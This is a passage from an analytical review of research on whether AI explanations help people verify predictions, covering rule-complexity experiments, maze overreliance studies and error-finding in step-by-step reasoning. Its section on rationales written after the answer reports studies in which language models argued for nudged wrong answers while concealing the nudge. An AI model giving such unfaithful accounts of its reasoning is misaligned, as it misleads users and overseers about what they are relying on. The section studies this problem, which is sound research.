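A more recent experiment on simplifying explanations had similar results. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants studied two examples of each with explanations, then classified six new specimens without explanations. Some explanations merged details that led to the same result, so that a flower's habitat became "water or mud" instead of one or the other. Others left out details that made no difference. Merging details significantly improved accuracy, and leaving out irrelevant ones significantly reduced response time.

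This experiment tested learning rather than verification, so the results may not apply to verification. But the label "water or mud" is its own definition, so people don't have to look it up as they would with "windy". In that respect it resembles the unnamed concepts that were quicker to use in the alien experiments.

### Accuracy

The effects on accuracy were much less clear than the effects on time. In the 2019 experiments, no feature of the rules significantly affected accuracy. Both groups attribute this to telling participants to put accuracy before speed, and Narayanan and colleagues also cite their screening of participants. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, participants would make mistakes instead of taking longer.

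The accuracy changes in the 2018 study may have been larger than the paper suggests. Narayanan and colleagues report a weight of −0.017 per added line in the medical version and say it comes from a logistic regression, which estimates changes in log odds. A change in log odds that small would be undetectable in fewer than 900 answers, yet its p-value is 0.0001. The figures make sense only if they come from an ordinary linear regression, in which −0.017 means a drop of 1.7 percentage points. If so, going from 2 lines to 10 reduced accuracy by about 14 points in the medical version and 9 in the recipe version. Neither drop is negligible, though only the medical result is significant after correction.

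The same reading implies that going from one new concept to five raised accuracy by about 17 points for medicine and 9 for recipes. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. The long delays caused by new concepts are consistent with this idea, but the experiment couldn't test it. The gain in accuracy no longer appeared in 2019.

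Participants' ratings followed response time more closely than accuracy. In both years, people found longer rules and rules with more concepts harder to use. This may indicate what makes an explanation pleasant to read. Lage and colleagues point out that it may also reflect how participants were paid, since those who finished sooner earned more per hour.

### Checking compared with producing an answer

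The 2019 study is the only one to compare verification directly with the other two tasks using the same rules. The next table shows how verification and the third task differed from simulation. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one. They are given relative to simulation, so a figure above 1 means people were more accurate than in simulation. Asterisks again mark significant results.

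| Experiment | Verification: time | Counterfactual: time | Verification: odds | Counterfactual: odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, recipes | +4.1 s | +13.7 s* | × 1.6 | × 0.18* |
| Length, medicine | +10.5 s* | +21.0 s* | × 2.5* | × 0.24* |
| Concepts, recipes | +15.4 s* | +19.9 s* | × 1.7 | × 0.46* |
| Concepts, medicine | +16.3 s* | +8.6 s | × 1.9 | × 0.69 |
| Repetition, recipes | +13.7 s* | +16.6 s* | × 1.2 | × 0.51* |
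| Repetition, medicine | +13.0 s | +20.3 s* | × 1.2 | × 0.34* |

Verification was slower than simulation in all six experiments, significantly so in four. It was also slightly more accurate in all six, but only one of these differences was significant. People answered counterfactual questions least accurately in every experiment, and usually most slowly. If people got 90 percent of simulation questions right, the odds ratios imply that they would get 91 to 96 percent of verification questions right and 62 to 86 percent of counterfactual ones.

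The small advantage in accuracy doesn't show that verification is easier than simulation, because guessing helps far more with a yes-or-no question than with a set of boxes to tick. Someone who can work out the answer 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise will get 90 percent of verification questions right, but little more than 80 percent of simulation questions.

Guessing can't explain the poor results on counterfactual questions, which also had two possible answers. These questions required two checks. The change to the input always made a different rule apply, so a participant who answered "yes" whenever a new rule applied would have been right only half the time.

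### Why checking took longer

Simulation was quicker than verification, which is a little surprising because Narayanan and colleagues had chosen verification as the simplest task of its kind. The effort of entering a response can't explain the difference, since ticking boxes for simulation takes longer than clicking "yes" or "no" for verification.

In their 2018 paper, Lage and colleagues attributed the delay to an extra checking step in both verification and counterfactual questions. This fits their later suggestion that people simulated first and then compared, and it would explain why simulation was the fastest task and counterfactual questions were usually the slowest. The explanation remains a conjecture, because the researchers recorded only response times and answers, and the design of the questions could account for the delay in at least two other ways.

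One possible reason verification took longer than simulation is that people simulating an output could stop reading at the first permitted food. Each verification question recommended two foods from different categories, and participants had to find both in the dictionary and compare them with the whole output side of the rule. If this caused the delay, the difference in time between the two tasks should grow as the output side gets longer. Lage and colleagues varied its length from two terms to five, so this could be tested with their data, but in their regression they estimated a single effect of output length for all three tasks.

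The order of the questions could also have made verification look slower than it was. Participants always saw a verification question first, then a simulation question, then a counterfactual one. Every session therefore began with a verification question, when people were still getting used to the screen. According to the 2018 paper, the three questions in each block also had the same logical structure, so participants would have had some practice with that structure before they reached the simulation question. Question order can't explain the delays on counterfactual questions, which came last and should have benefited most from practice.

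A simple follow-up experiment would randomise the order of the tasks and use rules that permit exactly one output. If verification were still slower, the explanation that it involves an extra step would be much more convincing.

### Who took part, and what they read

The 2019 study excluded 59 percent of its recruits, compared with 25 percent in 2018. Its practice questions added simulation and counterfactual tasks, which were harder to pass by either guessing or skill. In the medical version of the repetition experiment, only 52 of 150 people remained. Lage and colleagues argue that the excluded participants lacked training that a real user would have, which is reasonable if the system is for specialists. But more than half of an online sample couldn't reliably follow the rules after a tutorial, and for a system used by shop assistants or patients, that may matter more than any of the response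 times.

The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, which let them control one feature at a time. But in 2019 they wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels, so the results for length come from just six decision sets. If the ten-line examples happened to contain an awkward rule, the delay it caused would appear in the regression as an effect of length. Recruiting more participants wouldn't solve this, since they would all read the same rules. The medical questions copied the logical structure of the recipe questions, so the agreement between the two settings is also weaker support than it seems.

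The pay also created an incentive that conflicted with the instructions. Participants in 2019 received $3 for a session that took 19.4 minutes on average, or about $9.30 an hour. Someone who finished in ten minutes earned nearly twice that rate, and the papers mention no bonus for correct answers. Some participants may have guessed on the hardest questions to finish sooner. The analysis of response times excludes wrong answers, so it would have left out many of those guesses, and the remaining times would understate how long the hard questions took.

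### What later studies add

No one seems to have directly replicated the three-task design. Later researchers have mostly kept simulation and counterfactual questions and dropped verification. Hase and Bansal used only those two, as did Bin Rawshan and colleagues. Nofshin and colleagues added a third task, but it was about "forbidden features", which a model should not use.

Later work has also found that people do worse on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people a decision tree for rating wines, participants predicted the AI's output correctly 75 percent of the time with the tree in view, but reversed its prediction in only 27 percent of counterfactual trials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in the counterfactual trials participants had to invent the change themselves and couldn't get half right by guessing. As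 in the alien experiments, the explanation's complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, although the more complex trees had only three levels, compared with two for the simpler ones.

Accuracy does fall as tasks get harder when they cover a wider range of difficulty. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand. Each participant calculated the output for one input and then said what the output would be for a slightly different input. The researchers counted the operations the model needed for each input, such as comparing or multiplying two numbers. In one tree, an input that reached an answer after five levels took 17 operations, and one that reached it after ten took 32.

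As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. With the largest neural networks, they could no longer do the task. Arithmetic probably makes errors more likely than looking up foods does, because a mistake in an early multiplication carries through to the end. Even so, the alien experiments don't justify concluding that people can check rules of any length if they have enough time.

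Shortness alone may also matter less than it appears to. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski (2026) tested whether people could predict the behavior of algorithms that were "available, compact, and aligned". Participants were right 85 percent of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions, compared with 54 percent when it did not. Compactness on its own had no significant effect, and neither did any pair of the conditions.

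### What designers can take from the results

Lage and colleagues addressed their advice to designers of systems that learn rules from data. These systems usually penalise complexity, and the designer has to decide which kinds to penalise. If the penalty is too strong, the rules become too simple to describe the data well. Earlier work on decision sets penalised overlap between rules, which amounts to discouraging repeated conditions. The alien experiments suggest that repetition is one of the easier kinds of complexity for readers to handle, so designers could allow more of it where it makes the rules more accurate, and focus on limiting new concepts and length.

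The advice on naming concepts applies best to explanations that someone reads once. A customer who sees a single recommendation will probably do better with the conditions written out in full. Staff who see the same rules every day can learn the names, and the experiments provide little evidence about such readers.

Presentation also matters, although there is less evidence for this. In pilot studies, Narayanan and colleagues found that rules were easier to follow than the same content in paragraphs, and that showing conditions and outputs in different colours helped people find what they needed. They chose the layout with the highest accuracy and satisfaction, so people could take considerably longer to respond with a less careful design.

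Lage and colleagues also propose that researchers could save money by testing explanations with simulation alone, since the same features slowed people down in all three tasks. The support for this is mostly visual, because the regressions assume rather than test that each feature adds the same number of seconds in every task. Simulation also can't measure how often people accept wrong recommendations, and for a salesperson checking tents, accepting a bad recommendation usually matters more than spending another ten seconds on it. Both alien studies had the data to separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, but reported only overall accuracy.

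## When a consistent rationale shows that the answer is right

Outside the alien experiments, a prediction can follow from its rationale and still be wrong. How much a person can rely on a consistent prediction depends on whether the rationale's premises are true, and whether the person can check them with less effort than solving the problem alone.

### Three verdicts on one prediction

A prediction can be correct, it can be consistent with its rationale, and the rationale can be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the prediction. Any of these can be true without the other two. Most of the cases below use the rule that a country's capital is its largest city, which gives the right answer for Peru but the wrong one for Australia.

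| Case | Consistent? | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that picks capitals by size answers "Lima" for Peru and states the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model that has memorised Peru's capital answers "Lima" and states the rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that picks capitals by size answers "Sydney" for Australia and states the rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model repeats a user's guess of "Sydney" and states the rule | Yes | No | No |
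| A program rightly calls a review positive and shows its two largest weights, which add up to a negative total, but not the starting value that tipped the balance | No | Yes | Yes, though incomplete |
| A model that has memorised Australia's capital answers "Canberra" and states the rule | No | Yes | No |

The two models that answer "Lima" look identical on the screen, and so do the two that answer "Sydney".

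The answer "Lima" is correct, but the rule given for it is false. Someone who knows this may wrongly reject the answer too. Fok and Weld point out that a person who avoids this mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

A model can also be wrong for a plausible reason. In an example from Fok and Weld, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that calls the review positive can cite real praise as its reason, but the review is negative overall.

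Consistency guarantees a correct answer only when the rationale is grounded in the input, its general premises are true, and the answer follows from them with certainty. The "Lima" example fails because a general premise is false. The example of the one-person tent for a family of three fails because a preference for light tents supports the choice but doesn't prove it right. A consistency check therefore replaces the question of whether the answer is right with questions about the premises, which is useful if those are easier to answer.

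If nobody checks the premises, consistency is weak evidence, because most wrong answers are consistent too. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and that 1 percent of its right answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones conflict with their rationales. These rates are roughly in line with what Ovalle and colleagues found for reasoning traces in English. The probability that a consistent answer is right is then

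> (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

which is hardly better than the 0.80 the user started with. An inconsistent answer, by contrast, is wrong 71 percent of the time. Finding an inconsistency is informative, but fewer than 3 percent of this model's answers contain one.

### Rationales written after the answer

A consistency check uses only the input, the rationale and the prediction, not how the model arrived at the prediction. So two models that produce the same text from the same input get the same verdict, even if only one reasoned as the text describes. A model that already has its answer can also write a rationale to fit it. Almost any answer follows from some set of premises, and a fluent writer can usually find a set that sounds sensible.

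Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that language models can argue for a wrong answer without mentioning what led them to it. They nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for example by giving them sample questions whose correct option was always "(A)", or by mentioning that the user favoured a certain answer. When the nudge pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models often wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers read mentioned the nudge.

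Models trained to reason at length before answering disclose more of what influenced their answers, but still leave much out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

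Tests with planted hints may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. A model that says "yes" both times must be wrong once, though it may give a coherent argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13 percent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on only 0.04 percent. These models are several generations old, but in 2026 Mayne and colleagues found that newer ones still sometimes give highly misleading explanations of how they decide.

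Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer. People often reach a solution by intuition and work out a justification later, and that justification can still prove the solution right. Conversely, the weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it reached a prediction, but nobody could use thousands of them to check whether the prediction is true.

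This argument is convincing when the user can check the premises. Otherwise, the user is relying on the model's judgment, and a rationale that conceals the real basis of that judgment misleads them about what they are relying on. A doctor who can't confirm a diagnosis from the explanation would want to know that the model had copied it from the referral letter.

### Fok and Weld's argument

*In Search of Verifiability* is about people who receive a recommendation from an AI, sometimes with an explanation, and make the final decision themselves. Fok and Weld want to know when explanations lead to *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Laid out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

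1. To do better than the AI, the person has to overrule some of its wrong recommendations. To do better than they would alone, they have to accept some right ones that they would otherwise have missed. Following the AI every time, or ignoring it every time, achieves neither.
2. The person therefore has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, case by case.
3. An explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets the person check the recommendation more cheaply than by solving the problem.
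4. Most explanations describe how the model decided, for example by showing which features mattered most. This seldom settles whether the decision was right.
5. In many tasks no explanation could settle it. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that neither the person nor the AI can observe.
6. Explanations will therefore rarely produce complementary performance.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Fok and Weld concede that their theory "may appear self-evident". If "lets the person check" just means "helps the person tell right from wrong", the step is true by definition. To make it testable, a researcher would need a measure of how easy checking is that doesn't depend on the team's results, such as how long people take to confirm or refute an answer with and without the explanation.

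The step has exceptions when read more strictly. A confidence score can help people decide which recommendations to accept without giving them anything to check. An explanation can do the same by showing that the model is unreliable. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis even without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept such cases but consider them rare, because a model's mistakes usually come with credible reasons and its correct answers sometimes come with bad ones.

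### Mazes and certificates

The clearest case for the argument is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and highlights it. A person can check the answer by following the highlighted path and looking for walls, so the work grows only with the length of the path. Without the highlighting, they would have to solve the maze themselves.

Fok and Weld compare this with the problems computer scientists call NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a colouring for every large network, but a computer can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

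As in the maze comparison, an explanation is useful when it makes an answer much easier to check than to find, for whoever is checking it. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly by visiting each square once.

Checks like these can be one-sided. A valid path proves that the exit can be reached, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because there may be another way through. To support the answer "no", the AI would need evidence other than a path, such as an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit.

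A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. Suppose an AI has to pick the closest of three exits from a maze. Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because another exit might be closer, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. They also expect that highlighting 90 percent of a path could be enough in the original task, since an explanation only has to make checking easier. They haven't tested these predictions.

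If checking is reliable, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person called Avery who classifies images correctly 80 percent of the time, with help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Avery can always tell when the AI is right, accepts those answers and does the rest alone. The expected accuracy is

> 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

The gain is small and depends on near-perfect checking. If Avery accepts a share *w* of the AI's wrong answers, accuracy falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *w*) × 0.8. If *w* is 3 percent, Avery would do slightly better without the AI. The calculation also assumes that Avery is no less accurate on the images the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right only on images that Avery would have classified correctly anyway, there is no gain.

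Avery's case also shows a problem with how researchers often measure reliance on an AI. They call it "appropriate" when people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. By that standard, Avery and a colleague who is right only half the time without help do equally well, although the colleague's accuracy with the AI is 55 percent. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the decision to rely on the AI by what the person could have known. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time acts sensibly by deferring to an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

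### When people bother to check

An explanation that makes checking possible helps only if people check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The studies mainly measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone choosing at random would accept 25 percent of them.

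The first study varied the size of the maze. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, highlighting reduced overreliance. If the published estimates are in log odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without highlighting.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. They had predicted this for the smallest mazes, which are easy to solve unaided, and count the prediction as confirmed. But the interval around that estimate is wide enough that highlighting could have made a large difference in either direction. On the medium mazes, the estimate favoured highlighting but was also quite uncertain. The study is therefore stronger evidence that highlighting helps on hard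 mazes than that it makes no difference on easier ones.

The second study is stronger evidence that the effort of checking matters, because it held the information constant. Another 170 people received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. A person could use the list to check the suggestion just as conclusively, but only by tracing each step. People who got the list accepted more wrong suggestions on both medium and hard mazes than those who saw the highlighted path, and they did no better than people who got no explanation.

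Two more studies varied how obvious the errors were and how much a correct answer was worth:

- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three errors.
- When a correct answer earned 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when it earned one cent. All 114 participants experienced both rates of pay.

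The blue path is an unrealistic explanation, because a system that could detect its own illegal moves should correct them instead of colouring them in.

In the last study, 76 people chose between doing a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to estimate how many credits each person would give up for an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

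These mazes were especially well suited to checking. The highlighted path was always valid when the AI was right and always crossed a wall when it was wrong, so checking the path could show either that the answer was right or that it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried a more ordinary task in two earlier studies, where people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the relevant text highlighted for some participants. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, which fits their theory, but they reached this explanation after seeing the results.

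### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Many explanations do little to reduce the work of checking an AI's answer, but make the answer more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations still help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have done best by always agreeing with it. This study therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

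Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88 percent when the AI also highlighted words supporting its answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, the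 explanation seemed to help even when the AI was wrong.

The logic questions show why consistent explanations did not protect participants from wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues took the explanations of correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. Participants therefore read a competent argument for whatever answer the AI recommended. They could find the flaw in a wrong one only by working through the question, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary. When the researchers coded participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, only 2 percent of those answering logic questions mentioned using explanations to check its answers.

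In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with explanations of image classifiers. They tested four methods in 19 studies of 50 people each. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that influenced a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to *prototypes*, which are patches of training images. The main task was to identify bird species, and they hid the species names so that participants had to judge the explanations rather than rely on what they knew about birds.

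In one set of studies, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table gives the average acceptance rates and the sensitivity (*d′*) calculated from them.

| Method | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
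| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

People accepted most predictions, whether correct or incorrect, and could barely tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The studies had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so they can't show how much of this acceptance came from the explanations.

Another set of studies kept participants from simply accepting every prediction by showing them explanations for four possible species and asking them to choose the correct one. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. With GradCAM heatmaps, participants chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong. For those same wrong predictions, they identified the species the model had predicted 53.6 percent of the time. The heatmaps gave people some idea of what the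 model had predicted, but almost no idea of whether the prediction was wrong.

People valued the explanations anyway. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones, such as autonomous driving. The participants were crowdworkers, and a bird expert might get more from the same images.

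### Evidence that helps

Explanations can help more when they supply facts the user lacks. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had people accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. By design, half of the answers were right, and each of the seven conditions had 75 participants. Participants gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

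People made the right decision 57.2 percent of the time when they heard only the answer, and 68.1 percent when they also heard the system's confidence. Adding a Wikipedia passage on the screen raised this to 77.6 percent. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 40 percent with confidence alone to 30 percent with the passage. These figures imply that *d′* rose from about 1.0 to 1.6.

The form of the evidence also affected accuracy. When people heard the same passage instead of reading it, they were right only 70.4 percent of the time, not significantly better than with confidence alone. When they heard a single sentence, they were right 75.6 percent of the time. The long spoken passage contained what people needed but was hard to use, like the written directions for mazes.

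People accepted many answers that the evidence they were shown didn't support. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and quoted a sentence about his birth and his religious order. The sentence says nothing about adoptive parents, so the answer fails a consistency check, but it seems plausible. González and colleagues attribute 60 to 65 percent of users' errors to plausible evidence of this kind.

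The design also made checking the evidence more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with evidence that failed to justify the answer, so people were never penalised for rejecting a correct answer because its evidence was poor.

### Counting the studies

Fok and Weld support their argument with the table of 29 experimental settings mentioned earlier, some of which come from the same paper. For each setting, they record whether the explanations enabled people to verify the AI's answer, and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

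| Explanations enabled verification? | Beat both alone? | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |

The match is perfect if we exclude the three ambiguous cases. Labelling five of the other 26 settings at random would have about a 1 in 66,000 chance of picking exactly the five successes. But that figure means little if the labellers knew the results. Fok and Weld made the judgments themselves and describe no procedure for them, so knowing that an experiment had succeeded could have made its explanations look easier to verify.

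Two similar tasks show how this might happen. In a study by Alicia Parrish and others, people answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with the help of written arguments. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also asked questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, but let people chat with a language model. Fok and Weld classify the first task as not enabling verification and the second as enabling it. Being able to ask follow-up questions could justify the different label, but Bowman and colleagues describe people in this position as having "no straightforward way to be certain" that their decisions are correct.

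The five successes are also less uniform than the table suggests:

- Bowman and colleagues found that people using the model beat it by about 10 percentage points and improved on their own unaided scores by up to 36. But the results cover only four of the five participants on each task. The researchers excluded the fifth for doing too well without help, since the experiment was meant for people who needed the model.
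- Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, had trivia players compete with a computer's help. They estimated how much each kind of explanation improved players' accuracy, but didn't report the computer's own score on the same questions.
- González and colleagues had no condition in which people answered the questions alone.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured overreliance. They found that highlighting improved accuracy on hard mazes compared with showing the AI's suggestion alone, which is a different comparison from beating both parties.
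- *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) is about people working interactively with a language model, as in the study by Bowman and colleagues, rather than checking a fixed rationale.

The trivia study is the most awkward of these because Bansal and colleagues list it among experiments that did not find complementary performance, noting that the computer could outperform top players. Fok and Weld both co-wrote that earlier paper, but *In Search of Verifiability* doesn't explain the change.

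The table also omits at least one relevant experiment. In *QED* (2020), raters judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, some with explanations that linked the question to a supporting passage. These explanations seem to be the kind that enables verification, but González and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as marginal.

A wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI may also explain the 21 failures. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent and the two together 75 percent. With a gap that wide, people would have struggled to improve on the AI with any kind of explanation. Some of the failures, like some of the successes, come from studies that didn't compare people's choices with what they could do unaided. Kim and colleagues, whose work is among the 21, compared them with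 chance instead.

A later meta-analysis supports the pessimistic half of the argument but doesn't test the rest. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and including an explanation made no significant difference. The study didn't sort explanations by how easily people could check them, so the average could hide a benefit limited to the checkable ones.

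## Finding the faulty step in a language model's reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning should be one of the easier rationales to check, because a person can compare each step with the input and the earlier steps. Researchers often ask people whether there is a faulty step and, if so, which one it is. Someone who rejects a solution on a hunch is unlikely to name the right step by luck.

### One error in five steps

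Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their study with a school arithmetic problem. A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question asks for its area in square feet. Suppose a model gives this solution, which contains one error:

| Step | Result of checking it |
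|---|---|
| 1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. | Sound |
| 2. 60 inches is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet. | False, because a foot is 12 inches |
| 3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. | Sound |
| 4. 120 inches is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet. | Sound |
| 5. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet. | Follows from steps 2 and 4, but carries the error forward |

The correct answer is 50. Someone who works out the area independently will know that 60 is wrong, but still has to trace the mistake back from step 5 to step 2. Someone who has forgotten how many inches are in a foot can see that steps 2 and 4 convert inches differently, but can't tell which is right. If step 5 had read "5 × 10 = 50", the answer would have been correct despite the mistake in step 2.

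The work grows quickly with the number of steps. Five steps make ten pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Only four of the ten pairs matter here, because step 2 uses step 1, step 4 uses step 3, and step 5 uses steps 2 and 4, but the reader has to work out which four they are.

False alarms also become more likely as solutions get longer. If a person wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound steps, independently each time, the chance that they accept a flawless solution of *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is 90 percent for five steps and 13 percent for a hundred.

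### Disagreement about where the error is

In the bathroom example, the faulty step is obvious once someone points it out. On harder material, even experts often disagree about which step is faulty. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three language models solve difficult physics questions in numbered steps. They defined the error as the first step that makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error, and neither does leaving out a proof, but a false claim made while exploring does.

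In a pilot, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. The table shows how often any two of them agreed.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Is there an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43.4% |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% |

Some of this disagreement came from uncertainty about how to treat exploration, which the researchers later resolved. But agreement was still modest in the main study, where physicists and a pair of debating language models labelled the solutions separately. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4 percent of the time, against about 15 percent expected by chance. An experimenter who scores people against a single "correct" step may therefore mark some reasonable responses wrong.

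Yeadon and colleagues also found that 24 of their 237 solutions reached the right answer despite containing a false step, so a person who checked only the answers would have accepted all 24.

### The same reasoning in four formats

Planting an error avoids most of the uncertainty about where it is. Zhou and colleagues used planted errors to test whether a better layout helps people find them. Their 125 participants, all undergraduates, each judged ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, with four to seven steps per solution. If they called a solution incorrect, they had to say which step was wrong. Each person saw one of four formats:

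- Plain text.
- Text in highlighted segments, shown one step at a time.
- Pseudo-code, in which each line defines or updates a quantity.
- A graph, in which lines connect each quantity to the ones it depends on.

The formats other than plain text were interactive. They also put the problem and a short summary beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
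|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the correct verdicts as error detection, but these figures also include verdicts on correct solutions. The pool held 450 faulty solutions and 50 correct ones, and each participant saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one. A participant who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent, which is higher than the average for any format.

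With this mix, a format could raise the score just by making people more suspicious. Calling solutions incorrect at random 79 percent of the time would match the plain-text average, and doing so 95 percent of the time would match the graph average. The figures for locating the error are therefore much better evidence. A random guess among four to seven steps is right only 14 to 25 percent of the time, so suspicion alone can't explain why people located so many more errors with the graph.

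The lopsided mix let every participant see all nine types of planted error, including wrong operators, missing steps and faulty unit conversions. The researchers considered a balanced set of 18 solutions too tiring. They could have given each person five faulty and five correct solutions, and rotated the error types between participants. Only about 31 people per format judged a correct solution, and each judged just one, so the study provides little evidence about how often people reject correct solutions.

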